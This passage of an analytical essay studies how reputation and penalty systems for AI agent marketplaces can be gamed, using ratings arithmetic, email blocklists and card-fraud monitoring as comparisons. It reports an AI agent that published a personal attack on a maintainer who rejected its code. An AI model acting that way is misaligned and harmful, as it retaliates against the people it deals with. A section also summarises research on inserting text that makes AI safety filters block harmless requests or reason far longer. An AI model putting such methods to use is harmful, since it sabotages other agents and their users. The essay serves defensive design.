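Raising an agent's score to a threshold T takes about T / (100 − T) times as many ratings as lowering it to T from the same distance. The ratio is 9 at a threshold of 90 and 19 at 95. At 50, both take the same number of ratings.

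| Honest ratings | Zeros needed to pull a mean of 95 below 90 | Perfect ratings needed to lift a mean of 85 to 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 5 |
| 100 | 6 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 56 | 500 |

A long record helps protect an innocent agent, which is presumably why ENISA observed that bad-mouthing has limited effect for statistical reasons. But a rival can easily afford 56 fake ratings where each costs a fraction of a cent, and most agents have short records.

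Inflated ratings make the problem worse. ENISA cites reports that eBay feedback was unrealistically positive because traders feared retaliation if they complained. When almost every agent has a mean rating above 90, a platform can only separate good agents from mediocre ones by setting its threshold near the top of the scale, where a single zero does the most damage.

Complaint rates work the same way. The agent with 6 complaints in 2,000 messages has a rate of 0.3%, on a platform with a limit of 0.5%. Five false complaints bring it to 11 in 2,005, or 0.55%. The dishonest agent with 30 complaints in 2,000 interactions needed 4,000 staged events to get down to the same limit.

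A suspended agent also can't recover by doing good work. Four perfect ratings would bring the agent at 86.4 back to 90, but it can't earn them while customers can't hire it. One zero can therefore keep the agent out permanently unless somebody removes the false rating or the penalty expires. If the marketplace used the median instead of the mean, the rival would need about 10 zeros instead of one.

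### A British seller on Amazon

The best recent precedent involves a human seller. *Amazon blocks UK seller's whole account 3 days after reinstating the listing* (Rijo, 2026) describes a seller on Amazon's British site who posted about his suspension on the company's forum around the end of July 2026. He said a competitor had targeted him for about two weeks because he charged less.

A few buyer accounts ordered an Amazon seller's goods, asked for refunds and left one-star feedback. The same accounts then complained that the goods were counterfeit. Amazon took down the listing but restored it a few days later, after the seller sent in invoices. Buyers then placed more orders and cancelled them within hours, but they could still leave one-star feedback, and some of it called him a scammer. Three days after restoring the listing, Amazon suspended his entire account, again for alleged counterfeiting.

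He sent the invoices again. Amazon then emailed that the product was cleared for sale, but his account stayed suspended. Its staff told him to wait 72 hours, and about 48 had passed when he wrote. He had also spent hours gathering evidence linking the buyer accounts to the competitor and had sent it to Amazon's British management, but had received no reply.

An Amazon forum moderator agreed to raise the seller's complaint with other teams, but admitted to having "almost zero ability to assist with buyer related situations". The moderator worked on the seller side of the marketplace and had little access to data about buyers. So although the seller could prove that his goods were genuine, the moderator couldn't check whether the buyers were genuine customers.

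The story rests on the seller's word, and Amazon did not confirm that a competitor was involved. The moderator also suggested that the seller may have lacked the written permission some brands require, which invoices don't prove even if they show that the goods are genuine. In that case, the complaints could have been malicious and the suspension still within the rules. Rijo also reports that the head of a firm that manages Amazon accounts described such attacks as repeatable, set off by particular keywords, and undetected by Amazon. That is an informed opinion, but it comes from someone whose business is helping sellers with their accounts.

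The attack, if it happened as described, cost very little, because the attacker got refunds on the first orders and cancelled the later ones. The seller suspected that the competitor was shipping the first batch to its own customers, which would have covered part of the cost.

An agent that sells translations or data would be easier to frame than this seller in some respects, because its customers can buy, complain and cancel within seconds and leave no delivery addresses that could link one false customer to another. If payments run over a public blockchain, the victim can trace where the buyers' money came from, although buyers whose money came from the same source may only have used the same exchange.

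### Provoking false alarms in AI filters

Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested whether an attacker could make AI filters block harmless requests. They used ordinary questions, programming tasks, maths problems and reading exercises that the filters normally let through. After they inserted a short piece of text that did not look harmful, Llama Guard 3, a filter published by Meta, blocked over 97% of the requests.

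The 97% result needs some discounting because the researchers had full access to the filter's internals. That is realistic for Llama Guard, which anyone can download, but not for a provider's private filter. The attacker must also be able to put text into the victim's requests, for example by supplying a tampered template or controlling another agent in the same system. The researchers also tested weaker attackers and found that one who could tamper with a ChatGPT model's additional training could make it refuse 78% of requests, but a rival would rarely have that much access. The filters in these tests also date from 2024 or earlier.

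A rival needs less access if the agent reads public documents. In *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) tested systems that look up documents before answering a question. They paired harmless and harmful questions with documents containing varying amounts of harmful text, in medicine, chemistry and general subjects. Harmful text in the documents could make a model refuse a harmless question. How often this happened depended on the amount of harmful text, its arrangement, the subject and the model. The study did not cover sabotage, but anyone who can publish a page that the agent will retrieve can contaminate its documents on purpose. The proposed fix, which adjusts the model's internal processing while it answers, reduced the mistaken refusals and kept the justified ones.

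*From Shield to Target* (2026) tested hostile text that slows a filter down instead of making it decide wrongly. Newer filters often reason at length before they decide, and the text made them reason for up to 148 times as long as usual. It worked on eight filter models, and the paper demonstrated the effect on web, desktop, coding and multi-agent systems. Where several agents shared one filter, the delay stalled all of them. Simple defences did not adequately solve the problem.

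These experiments show that outsiders can cause refusals and delays, but none ended in a suspended account. The attacks would frame an agent only if a platform penalized it for those refusals or delays. Some platforms have rules that could do this, such as Anthropic's thresholds for warning business customers. If a provider suspended accounts after 10 violations and counted every blocked request, an agent under the 97% attack would lose its account after about 11 requests. A marketplace that hid agents for failing to respond would also punish one whose filter had stalled.

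A human review would help more here than when a rival sends an agent real threats, because a reviewer who reads the blocked requests would see harmless questions with an odd phrase attached. The provider could also notice that an account with a clean record suddenly had nearly all its requests blocked, which fits a fault or an attack better than a change in the owner's intentions.

### Accusations have become cheap to write

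Platforms that ask reporters for a written reason rely partly on the effort of writing one to discourage false reports. Until recently, a person who wanted to make 80 different accusations had to think up each one. An AI agent can write them in minutes, and an incident in early 2026 showed that agents will also write accusations about people.

An OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. Shambaugh, one of its maintainers, rejected the code because the project requires a human to be involved in new contributions. The agent then published a personal attack on him. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he had seen took the agent's side, mostly where people had followed a link to the agent's post and had not read his account or the full discussion. The news site Ars Technica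 then covered the story with quotations that Shambaugh had never written, and admitted that AI had made them up.

His estimate is an impression, not a survey result. When he wrote, the agent's operator had not yet come forward, and he didn't know whether a person had told the agent to attack him. He argues that the danger is much the same either way, since one person with a hundred agents could defame thousands of people. One reader objected that it matters a great deal who gave the order, because agents' owners can otherwise pass off deliberate harm as a malfunction. The reader is right where a platform wants to punish false reporters, because an operator who ordered a false report deserves a heavier penalty than one whose agent acted without such an order.

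Shambaugh was a person, and no automated rule penalised him, so his case is evidence only about how much effort accusations take to make and how persuasive they are. Checking accusations takes time. If a ClawHub moderator needed half an hour to check each of the 20 skills that four accounts could hide, restoring them all would take 10 hours.

A written reason still helps if it makes a claim that someone can test. A program can often check a claim like "this skill asks for a password it doesn't declare", but "this publisher is a scammer" gives a moderator nothing to check. ENISA similarly noted that a message reported as spam is its own evidence, while a complaint about physical goods needs something more, and it suggested a photograph. Image generators have since made photographs much weaker evidence.

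### When framing pays

A rival who cares only about money will frame a competitor when

cost of reporting + (chance of being caught × punishment) < expected gain

Suppose a translation agent earns $200 a day and its rival would pick up a fifth of its customers, worth $40 a day, if it disappeared. Four false reports would hide the agent for three days, so the rival would gain $120. The rival buys four accounts at $5 each. The marketplace catches false reporters one time in five and bans their accounts, so the expected punishment is 0.2 × $20 = $4, which brings the total cost of the attack to $24.

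Catching every false reporter would raise the cost of the attack only to $40, because the accounts are all the rival can lose. At the original detection rate, punishment alone would deter the attack only if it exceeded ($120 − $20) / 0.2 = $500. A ban hurts the rival that much only if it covers something the rival values, such as its own seller account, and the marketplace first has to trace the four reporters to that account.

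ENISA says the punishment generally has to exceed the potential gain from cheating. That is enough only if the platform catches every cheater. If it catches one in five, the punishment has to be about five times the gain, less what the cheater has already spent.

Shortening the suspension works better in this example. If a moderator restored the agent after two hours, the rival would gain about $3.33 and lose money on the attack even if nobody caught the rival. An automatic penalty with a quick review can therefore be safer than a slower process with harsh punishments for false reports, if the platform has enough reviewers.

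The motive for an attack is strongest where two agents split a market. In a crowded category, all the remaining agents share the customers of the one that disappears, so the rival who pays for the attack gets only a small part of the benefit. But under ClawHub's rule the same four accounts could hide 20 skills, which would have cut the cost to $1 per target.

An attacker can also extort money from the victim. The translation agent would lose $600 in three days, five times what the rival would gain, so its owner might pay a few hundred dollars to avoid the reports. The attacker doesn't need a competing business, and may not need to file any reports if the threat is believable. ENISA cites a November 2004 survey in which 38% of respondents said they had received retaliatory feedback in the previous six months, been victims of feedback extortion, or both. The figure concerns eBay's human traders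 and doesn't separate extortion from revenge.

Harsher punishment for false reports also affects honest users, because fewer of them will report real malware if they fear losing their accounts over a mistake. OpenClaw warns that abusing the report feature can lead to a ban, but doesn't explain how staff tell a mistake from malice. A marketplace can reduce this harm by punishing only patterns that honest mistakes seldom produce, such as the same four accounts reporting the same 20 skills on one day. An attacker can avoid that pattern by using more accounts and spreading the reports out, but this makes the attack slower and more expensive.

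## What does email reputation teach?

Mail systems have automatically screened unknown senders for more than twenty years, and spammers have attacked those systems for as long. Anyone can write to any email address, so the receiving server has to accept each message, refuse it or file it as spam, often with little information about the sender beyond a network address and a domain (the name after the @ sign).

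### How a mail server checks a stranger

The oldest check is a blocklist, a published list of network addresses or domains that its operator considers abusive. The receiving server reverses the sender's network address, appends the list's name, and looks up the result in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names. If DNS returns an entry, the sender is listed, and the server can refuse the message and return a bounce notice.

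In *HADES Attack*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) examined 190 million bounce notices that Coremail, a large Chinese email company, received over 15 months. Servers for 307,244 domains had refused mail because of a blocklist, and over 90% of those domains used lists from one organisation, Spamhaus. When the researchers' own mail server was on Spamhaus's list, seven of 15 popular email services rejected more than 99% of its messages. One wrong entry can therefore stop a company's email from reaching many of its customers.

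Blocklist operators depend heavily on spamtraps, which are email addresses that no real person uses, and assume that only a spammer would write to one. But Li and colleagues found that many Spamhaus traps sit on misspellings of popular domains, so an honest sender can hit one by mistyping an address. Coremail's customers tried to send 187,990 messages to Spamhaus traps over 15 months, though nobody knows how many of these resulted from typing errors.

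### Gmail's first reputation score

*Sender Reputation in a Large Webmail Service* (Taylor, 2006) describes how Gmail scored the domain behind a message instead of the network address. According to a reader's summary, *Gmail's spam filtering* (Metro, 2007), each domain had a score from 0 (all spam) to 100 (no spam). Gmail calculated the score from users' clicks on "Report Spam" and "Not Spam" and from how its filters had classified the domain's earlier messages. Mail from domains below about 5 counted as spam, mail from domains above about 80 counted as good, and everything in between went to a second, statistical filter.

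The score therefore settled only the clear cases, but these were the majority. Spammy domains clustered around 0 and good ones between 90 and 100, with eBay at 98.2. Buchheit (2007), Gmail's creator, used these figures in *Email blackmail is unnecessary* to argue against a plan by five large American internet providers to charge businesses for guaranteed delivery.

Taylor considered scores near 0 reliable because users who disagreed would have moved the messages out of their spam folders. But Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen later acknowledged in *The War Against Spam* that many users hardly ever check those folders. A wrongly low score could last because few people saw the domain's mail and the filter's own verdicts kept the score down. A suspended agent that can't earn good ratings has the same problem.

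Virus Bulletin's *Gmail slashes spam FPs* (2006) reports a survey of newsletters that people had asked to receive. Gmail wrongly filtered 2.97% of them, down from 44% the previous quarter, while Hotmail wrongly filtered 18.2%. Virus Bulletin called the 44% a freak peak, and the survey doesn't show how much the reputation score contributed to the improvement.

### The rules for bulk senders today

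Gmail now publishes its thresholds. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* defines a bulk sender as one that has sent close to 5,000 messages or more to personal Gmail accounts within 24 hours. A sender that does this once is permanently classed as a bulk sender. Google adds up all the mail from a primary domain, so a shop that sends 2,500 messages from its main domain and 2,500 from a subdomain in a day is a bulk sender.

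| Requirement | Penalty for failing it |
|---|---|
| Authenticated mail, an encrypted connection and valid address records | Gmail slows or refuses the messages, or files them as spam |
| User complaints below 0.1%, and never 0.3% or more | Delivery gets worse as the rate rises; above 0.3%, Google won't help with delivery problems |
| One-click unsubscribe in marketing mail, with requests honoured within 48 hours | Google won't help with delivery problems |

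Google calculates the complaint rate daily and began enforcing the requirements more strictly in November 2025. For a sender of 5,000 messages a day, 0.1% is 5 complaints and 0.3% is 15.

In this list of penalties, outright refusal applies only to faults that a machine can verify, such as a missing signature. Complaints, which can be mistaken or malicious, have a more gradual effect. Sixteen false complaints, if Gmail counted them all, would hurt a sender of 5,000 messages but would not trigger a ban by themselves. The sender would also lose access to Google's help until its complaint rate had stayed below 0.3% for seven days in a row.

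### Blocked with a bad neighbour

Several people often share one network address, for example behind an office router, and internet providers reassign addresses from one customer to another. In *Quantifying the Impact of Blocklisting in the Age of Address Reuse*, Ramanathan, Hossain and colleagues (2020) measured how often blocklists include such addresses. They found shared addresses by contacting users of the BitTorrent file-sharing network and looking for two or more who answered from the same address at once. They found reassigned addresses by checking the logs of small measuring devices in people's homes for devices whose address changed daily.

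A study of 151 public blocklists found 2.2 million IP addresses on them over 83 days. About 60% of the lists contained at least one address shared by several users, and about 53% contained at least one that was reassigned from one user to another. The study identified 29,700 shared and 22,700 reassigned addresses, together about 2% of all those listed. The true share is probably higher, because the method misses networks without BitTorrent users or measuring devices.

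Most of the shared addresses had only two detectable users, but one had 78. Some listings lasted 44 days, all of the longer observation period. Reassigned addresses stayed listed for only three days on average, but if such an address passes to a new customer every day, the listing may block the spammer for one day and unrelated customers for the next two.

In a survey by Ramanathan and colleagues, 59% of 65 network operators used blocklists to block traffic directly. For reused addresses on spam lists, the researchers suggest greylisting instead, in which the receiving server temporarily rejects the first delivery attempt. Ordinary mail servers retry later, but much spam software doesn't. During a flood attack, they recommend blocking every listed address and accepting the harm to bystanders.

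Companies that send newsletters through a shared service have the same problem. Google's *Email sender guidelines* warn that any sender's activity on a shared IP address affects the reputation of the others. Some blocklists go further. Uceprotect, for example, lists whole blocks of addresses and even entire networks. Scoring domains instead of addresses solves the problem only for agents that have their own domain.

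### Spam spread thin

Spammers whose addresses were blocklisted began to send from more addresses. This became known as snowshoe spam, because a snowshoe spreads a traveller's weight over the snow. Snowshoe spammers spread their mail over many addresses and domains "to dilute reputation metrics and evade filters", in Spamhaus's words, quoted in CircleID's *Snowshoe Spam* (2014). By February 2009 the technique accounted for 20–30% of connections at typical mail servers, according to Spamhaus's *A Snowshoe Winter* (2009). Cisco found that snowshoe spam rose from 7% of all spam in November 2013 to 15% in April 2014, eWeek reports.

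Spamhaus also reproduces a seller's offer of nine blocks of addresses for $70,875 a month, with capacity for 8 million messages a day on each block. Each block had 256 addresses, so the price was about $31 a month per address, or 3 cents per thousand messages at full capacity. The seller promised to replace blocks that Spamhaus had listed, though not within the first 60 days. The replacements would let customers keep sending after a listing.

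GMass, which sells mass-mailing software, tells customers that spreading a campaign over several accounts makes it nearly impossible for one account to reach 5,000 messages a day. But Google adds up the mail from a whole domain, so spreading it over accounts on the same domain doesn't lower the count. Even senders below 5,000 must authenticate their mail and keep complaints below 0.3%.

Another defence is to look for snowshoe domains before they send anything. In *Melting the Snow*, van der Toorn, van Rijswijk-Deij and colleagues (2018) searched the public directory records that a spammer has to set up in advance. They caught some snowshoe domains 2 to 104 days before the blocklists did, and a major Dutch internet provider adopted a list based on the method. However, up to 7% of the domains they flagged were innocent, and the owner of a domain that has never sent mail has no good record to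 point to. A marketplace that suspended new agents because their registrations looked alike would put honest newcomers in the same position.

### Staged friendliness

A new domain has no sending history, so Google advises its owner to start with a few messages to interested recipients and increase the volume slowly. Senders call this warming up. Warm-up networks fake it by connecting their members' mailboxes to software that sends friendly messages between the accounts, opens and answers the messages, and moves them out of the spam folder.

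Namefi's *The Cat-and-Mouse War of Email Sender Reputation* explains why warm-up networks could work. Mailbox providers can't ask people whether they want a message, so they infer it from whether recipients open, answer, keep or report it. Namefi lists warm-up networks among the tricks that providers shut down, but it sells domain names, and its history doesn't measure how well warm-up worked. Under Taylor's old score, a spammer would have needed about four staged messages to dilute each spam message enough to reach 80.

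The mailboxes in a warm-up network write mostly to one another, and a provider that hosts many of them can see that. Two agents that praise each other on different marketplaces are harder to catch, because each marketplace sees only half of the exchange.

Taylor and colleagues describe how spammers exploited the good reputation of free mail services by opening thousands of accounts there, so their mail was authenticated and came from a trusted domain. The services required newcomers to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out programs, but the spammers passed the puzzles to people, some of whom didn't know what they were helping with. Fraudsters could similarly run their agents through a well-regarded platform that signs every request.

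### Forged senders and planted evidence

Email's basic design lets a sender write any name in the "From" line, so a blocklist that relies on that line can list the wrong domain. Li and colleagues tested this on their own domains by sending messages that failed the standard identity checks. Three blocklist providers, including Spamhaus, listed the domains anyway. The owner of a listed domain can also lose the domain itself, because four registries, which together manage 51 endings such as .com, delete domains that appear on blocklists.

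Genuine mail can also get an innocent sender blocklisted. The researchers showed that an outsider can cause someone else's mail server to write to spamtraps. They tested this using only their own harmless servers, which ended up on the blocklists of 14 of the 29 providers they studied within three minutes to 24 hours. Most of the listings lasted a week or more. Five of the 14 providers acknowledged the problem, and one was willing to fix it, while others held back because of the cost.

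A message in a spamtrap proves that a server sent it, but not that anyone there meant to. A marketplace that planted decoy listings to catch abusive agents would have to allow for the same possibility, since someone else's instructions could lead an honest agent to a decoy.

### The 2016 subscription bombing

On the weekend of August 13–14, 2016, unknown attackers used bots to enter more than 100 government email addresses into sign-up forms across the web, at over 1,000 requests a minute. According to Spamhaus' *Subscription Bombing* (2016), the resulting mail made the mailboxes useless for a considerable time. About half of it came from account sign-ups at WordPress sites, not from newsletters. Brian Krebs was also a target and received a new confirmation message every two or three seconds, as he reported in *Massive Email Bombs Target .Gov Addresses* (Krebs on Security, 2016).

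The list owners' own systems sent the mail, without any forgery, because a stranger had typed other people's addresses into the sign-up forms. Spamhaus put the largest sources on its blocklist. Word to the Wise's *Subscription bombing, ESPs and Spamhaus* (2016) reports that the listings covered tens of networks, including companies that send newsletters for others. Spamhaus accused each service of failing to verify new subscribers and told it to add a CAPTCHA and confirmed opt-in, which means emailing new subscribers to ask whether they signed up. Many of the lists already used confirmed opt-in, but it hardly helped because the confirmation messages themselves were flooding people's inboxes.

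The listings identified the right machines but often gave the wrong reason for listing them. They were still useful, because complaint rates had not revealed the attack. Word to the Wise's *Ongoing subscription form abuse* (2016) describes a mail service that sent 81,000 confirmations to nine addresses in two weeks without noticing. If the service sent 10 million messages in that time and each of the nine recipients reported 100 of them, the complaint rate would be 900 / 10,000,000 = 0.009%. That is far below any threshold, even though all nine had lost the use of their mailboxes.

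Many of the listings didn't block mail, so they worked as warnings. The newsletter services then shared lists of the victims' addresses and the addresses the bots had used. Spamhaus calls the clean-up quick and efficient in most cases. It is judging its own sanction, but Word to the Wise, a consultancy that works for senders, also thought the listings justified.

Preventing another such attack depended on thousands of website owners who had not been harmed themselves. An audit of 200 top online retailers after the attack found that only 3% used a CAPTCHA and 6% used confirmed opt-in, according to the Internet Society. ProPublica, a news organisation that lost its email for a day in a later attack, reports that an industry group asked bulk senders to label confirmation messages so that mailbox providers could filter them out during an attack. AI agents that email a confirmation to any address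 a customer types in could cause the same harm and be blamed in the same way.

### Tying mail to a domain

Three standards now make forgery harder. With SPF, a domain's owner publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. With DKIM, the sending server signs each message, and the receiver checks the signature against a key that the domain publishes. With DMARC, at least one of these checks has to pass for the domain in the "From" line, and the owner states what receivers should do with messages that fail. Through DMARC, the owner can also receive reports that help identify impostors. Gmail requires SPF or DKIM from every sender and all three from bulk senders.

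These standards let receivers tie reputation to a domain, which is more stable than a network address. Gmail could readily accept eBay's mail because spammers couldn't easily send authenticated mail under eBay's name. But Gmail accepts a DMARC policy of "none", with which a domain owner asks receivers to take no action against forgeries. It also doesn't require the domains to match for forwarded mail and mailing lists, so relaying remains a problem for email, as it is for agents.

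Authentication also can't show that a sender is honest. In Metro's summary of Taylor's figures, Gmail could authenticate 74% of good mail and about 40% of spam. If four out of five incoming messages were spam, 1,000 messages would include 320 authenticated spam messages and 148 authenticated good ones, so 68% of authenticated mail would be spam. Wong had foreseen this in *Meng's White Paper on Sender Authentication Deployment*, from the SPF Council. The paper's section for spammers recommends buying domains and signing the mail.

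An agent's signature has the same limits. It can stop a rival from acting under the agent's name, but a fraudster can sign too.

### Slowing senders down before blocking them

Gmail often answers a faulty message with a temporary refusal that identifies the fault, such as a missing DKIM signature. It also temporarily refuses mail from senders that exceed their quota. Google tells such senders to stop for at least ten minutes, try again with a single connection, and add connections one at a time. Permanent refusals have separate codes. Google says it enforces its rules gradually, but faster for domains that are new to bulk mail.

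When a mail provider slows a sender's messages, an honest sender with a badly configured server loses some time and learns what to repair. A spammer who needs to send millions of messages before anyone reacts loses much more from the same delay. Slowing does little against a spammer who already sends only a few messages from each IP address. It can also delay other senders' mail, because senders on a shared IP address share its quota, while each domain has its own quota.

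### Telling senders about complaints

Some mailbox providers run a feedback loop, which passes each complaint back to the sender so that the sender can stop emailing whoever complained. Gmail doesn't offer a traditional feedback loop, for privacy reasons, according to Twilio. Instead, it gives senders totals through a service called Postmaster Tools.

Dishonest senders can misuse individual complaints. Spamhaus reported in 2009 that snowshoe spammers had removed most spam-reporting addresses from their lists while continuing to mail everyone else, which may be why some internet providers struggled to collect evidence against them. Google chose not to sort its spam folder by how spammy each message looked. Taylor and colleagues explain that sorting would have helped users find mistakes, but spammers would have used the order to test their messages.

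A marketplace for AI agents must also choose between telling an agent which people complained about it and giving it only totals. If the marketplace identifies them, a dishonest agent can refund those customers and keep cheating the ones who don't complain. If it gives only totals, an agent that a rival has framed can't show that the complaints came from people who never used it.

### Getting off a blocklist

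Most of the 29 blocklist providers that Li and colleagues studied remove entries automatically after a while and consider requests for early removal. Several make repeat offenders wait longer. Six make early removal difficult, and three of those charge for it, up to $500. Another provider accepts requests only from the listed address itself, so customers whose hosting company controls the server can't apply.

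Word to the Wise holds that no legitimate blocklist charges for removal. A spammer who can rent a new address for $31 a month has no reason to pay $500 to clear an old one, so the people who pay will mostly be those who can't easily move, including innocent neighbours. A fee could still be defended as a way to fund reviews and discourage spammers from applying repeatedly. Uceprotect, which lists whole networks, is one of the three that charge, so it can earn money from the bystanders it lists. Its reach is small, at about 1% of the domains in the study.

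Word to the Wise also describes a company that copied real blocklists and charged senders for removal from the copies. Senders who paid stayed on the real lists. Similar offers to "clean" an agent's score would find customers among owners who can't see which record is hurting them.

### What carries over to agents

Domains are good things to attach a reputation to because they have owners, cost money every year and usually outlast any one server. An agent with its own domain can use most of this machinery. Many agents have only an account on someone else's platform, and the closest parallel to that platform is a newsletter service. Google holds newsletter services responsible for their clients' sending practices and tells them to remove spammers immediately. In 2016 these services could find addresses that had turned up on thousands of their clients' lists, which no single client could have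 noticed. A company that hosts agents can also see activity across its customers, and could remove a bad one before outsiders block the whole platform.

Gmail's complaint thresholds would work poorly for AI agents, because they assume high volume and most agents have short records. An agent that does 20 jobs a day would need 250 days to reach 5,000 jobs. A platform could measure complaints over months instead of days, but an abusive agent could then operate for months before its complaint rate revealed the abuse.

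That delay matters more for agents than for spam. An unwanted message wastes a few seconds of its reader's time, so a mail provider can wait for thousands of messages before it judges a sender. An agent with access to a bank account can do serious damage in a single transaction. And as the nine flooded mailboxes showed, a few people can be severely harmed while the overall rate stays low.

Email also leaves more of the decision to the people affected. Each mail server's operator chooses which blocklists to use, and in Taylor's design a user's own judgment of a sender seems to have overridden the general score for that user's mail. Someone who wants a newsletter can move it out of the spam folder even if everybody else reports it, but satisfied customers can't reverse a marketplace's ban on an agent.

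## What does fraud scoring teach?

Card companies also judge strangers in an instant, but they often learn later whether they were right, because cardholders dispute charges they never made. Fraud-scoring systems already screen purchases by agents that shop for people.

### How a payment gets declined

When a customer pays online, the merchant's payment processor sends the request through a card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, to the bank that issued the card. The bank can decline the payment, and the processor can block it earlier. Stripe, a large processor, scores each payment for fraud within a tenth of a second, according to ByteByteGo's *How Stripe Detects Fraudulent Transactions Within 100 ms*. The scores improve when merchants supply more data, and Stripe's *Protect yourself from card testing* lists the customer's network address, email, name and billing address among the useful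 details. An agent that leaves some of these out gives Stripe's model less information for scoring the payment.

ByteByteGo reports that about one online payment in 1,000 is fraudulent and that Stripe judges 99.9% of honest payments correctly. At those rates, about half of the payments Stripe blocks would be honest even if it caught every fraud. But a customer whose payment fails can usually try another card, while a suspended agent can't work at all.

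If a fraudulent payment gets through, the cardholder can dispute it through a process the industry calls a chargeback. The US Federal Trade Commission's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, and Statutory Relief* (2023) sets out the steps. The cardholder's bank returns the money and notifies the merchant's bank. The merchant can send evidence that the charge was valid. If the cardholder's bank rejects the evidence, it recovers the money from the merchant's bank, which collects it from the merchant. Either side can escalate the case.

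### Visa's limit for merchants

Card networks also sanction merchants that attract too many complaints. Visa (2025) merged its older schemes into the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program, which uses a rate-based score for payments made without a physical card:

ratio = (fraud reports + disputes) / settled payments

The cardholder's bank files the fraud reports, and Visa calculates the ratio every month. A merchant is "excessive" if it reaches both the ratio threshold and the minimum count for its region.

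| Region | Ratio from June 1, 2025 | Ratio since April 1, 2026 | Minimum fraud reports and disputes a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia Pacific, Canada, EU, US | 2.2% | 1.5% | 1,500 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1,500 |
| Central Europe, Middle East and Africa | 2.2% | 2.2% | 150, worth at least $75,000 |

Visa began charging fees in October 2025, as the processor Checkout.com explains in *Update to the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program (VAMP)*. A merchant in the "excessive" category owes $8 per dispute or fraud report, so 1,600 of them in a month would cost $12,800. A merchant's first breach in 12 months is free. Merchants that don't fix the problem in time can lose the ability to take cards, according to Stripe's *Dispute and fraud card monitoring programs*.

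Visa counts a payment twice if the cardholder's bank both reports it as fraud and disputes it. A shop with 100,000 payments and 800 such frauds would have a ratio of 1.6%, although only 0.8% of its payments were fraudulent. Disputes count even if the merchant wins them. Stripe explains that waiting for outcomes would delay the calculation by months, and that the networks care more about whether merchants prevent disputes. Visa excludes, however, disputes that a merchant settles through certain early-resolution services and fraud reports that meet its standard for compelling evidence.

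A fraudulent payment can count against a merchant even when the rules don't blame the merchant for it. Under 3-D Secure, the cardholder's bank confirms the customer's identity during checkout and bears the loss if the payment is fraudulent. *The fraud report is a third ledger* (Berryman, 2026) points out that the bank must still report the fraud, and that Visa adds the report to the merchant's ratio. An agent marketplace could easily make the same mistake by letting a complaint lower an agent's score after the marketplace's own review had cleared the agent.

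A company may be able to stay under the minimum of 1,500 by splitting its business among several names. Visa groups payments by the merchant's bank, its market and the business name on card statements, so each name can count as a separate merchant. Visa also sets a limit for each bank's whole portfolio of merchants, and splitting a business among names at the same bank doesn't lower the bank's total. Visa classifies a bank as above standard at 0.5% and excessive at 0.7%.

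When a bank's portfolio is excessive under this second limit, Visa also charges $8 per event for the bank's merchants with ratios of 0.5% or more. A merchant at 0.6% may therefore pay nothing at one bank and a fee at another, depending on each bank's other merchants. Because the portfolio limit is less than half the merchant limit, a bank also has a reason to drop merchants long before they reach 1.5%.

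In October 2026, Visa started another programme in the Asia Pacific region to catch risky merchants before they have enough sales for the ordinary limits to apply. Visa looks at payment counts, fraud, disputes and declined payments together, and doesn't publish the thresholds. Stripe may have to close an account that Visa identifies, and may add the merchant to a list that other merchants' banks can see. The listing makes it harder for a fraudster to start again elsewhere, but it could also follow a new business that had one bad month.

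Merchants enter Mastercard's main programme when they have at least 100 chargebacks and a chargeback rate of at least 1.5%. Mastercard charges them nothing in the first month over the limit, $1,000 in the second, and up to $100,000 a month from the nineteenth. They leave the programme after three consecutive months below the limit. A marketplace could copy this gradual increase for agents, except where an agent can do serious harm in its first month.

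### Chargebacks911 and the $1.95 sales

In April 2023, the FTC and Florida's attorney general sued Chargebacks911, a company that helps merchants respond to disputes. They alleged that from 2013 to 2019 it sold a service called Value-Added Promotions, whose real purpose was to dilute merchants' chargeback rates. According to the complaint, the company used prepaid gift cards to run small charges, such as $1.95, through its clients' merchant accounts, and calculated how many each client needed by the end of the month. More than 30 merchants used the service, for over four million charges, and Chargebacks911 took in more than $6 million.

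Each charge carried the name of a real person from the client's list of customers or prospects. That person received an email offering a promotional credit. Few people claimed the credit. A rule that every sale must belong to a named customer would therefore not have stopped the scheme. The timing of the charges was a better clue. The complaint quotes Gary Cardone, the chief executive, worrying that a client who ran too many charges late in the month would alert its bank. Another client asked for the charges to "drip" more slowly, and an employee agreed.

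The complaint quotes an email in which Cardone told a client that it needed 6,775 of these charges to reach a target of 2.75%. The complaint doesn't give any client's ratio before and after the padding. By the dilution formula, 6,775 extra sales allow about 186 more chargebacks (6,775 × 0.0275). Chargebacks911 typically charged $1 to $2 per sale, so hiding each chargeback cost the client roughly $36 to $73.

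One client, Apex Capital, used the service and still had a combined chargeback rate above 3% on its domestic accounts from October 2015 to September 2018. The FTC argues that the rate would have been higher without the service. Padding may have helped other clients stay in business. In an internal email, Cardone claimed that the company had got one large client out of a network's monitoring programme.

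The defendants settled. According to the FTC, the order, which needed a judge's approval, would stop them from providing these services to certain high-risk clients and from using techniques like Value-Added Promotions. Finextra's *FTC bars Chargebacks911 from working with high risk clients* reports that they also had to pay Florida $100,000 in penalties and $50,000 in legal costs. That is about 2.5% of what the service took in, so the restrictions on future business are probably the heavier part of the order. Chargebacks911 said the settlement was not an admission of wrongdoing.

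Under Visa's current rules, a fraud that produces both a report and a dispute needs 2 / 0.015, or about 133, fake sales to offset it. At Chargebacks911's prices, those sales would cost $133 to $267, which few frauds would bring in enough to cover. On a marketplace where a staged job costs one cent, they would cost $1.33. Mastercard also makes it harder to lower the rate at the last minute, because it divides this month's chargebacks by last month's payments, so fake sales on June 29 can improve only July's rate.

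### Floods of stolen cards

Outsiders can push a merchant's ratio the other way. In card testing, criminals run stolen card numbers through a merchant's checkout to see which still work, usually with small payments that cardholders are less likely to notice. Some payments succeed, and cardholders report them as fraud. Many more fail, which makes the merchant look risky to banks, and the banks may decline its honest customers even after the attack ends. Stripe warns that card testing can bankrupt a small merchant in hours.

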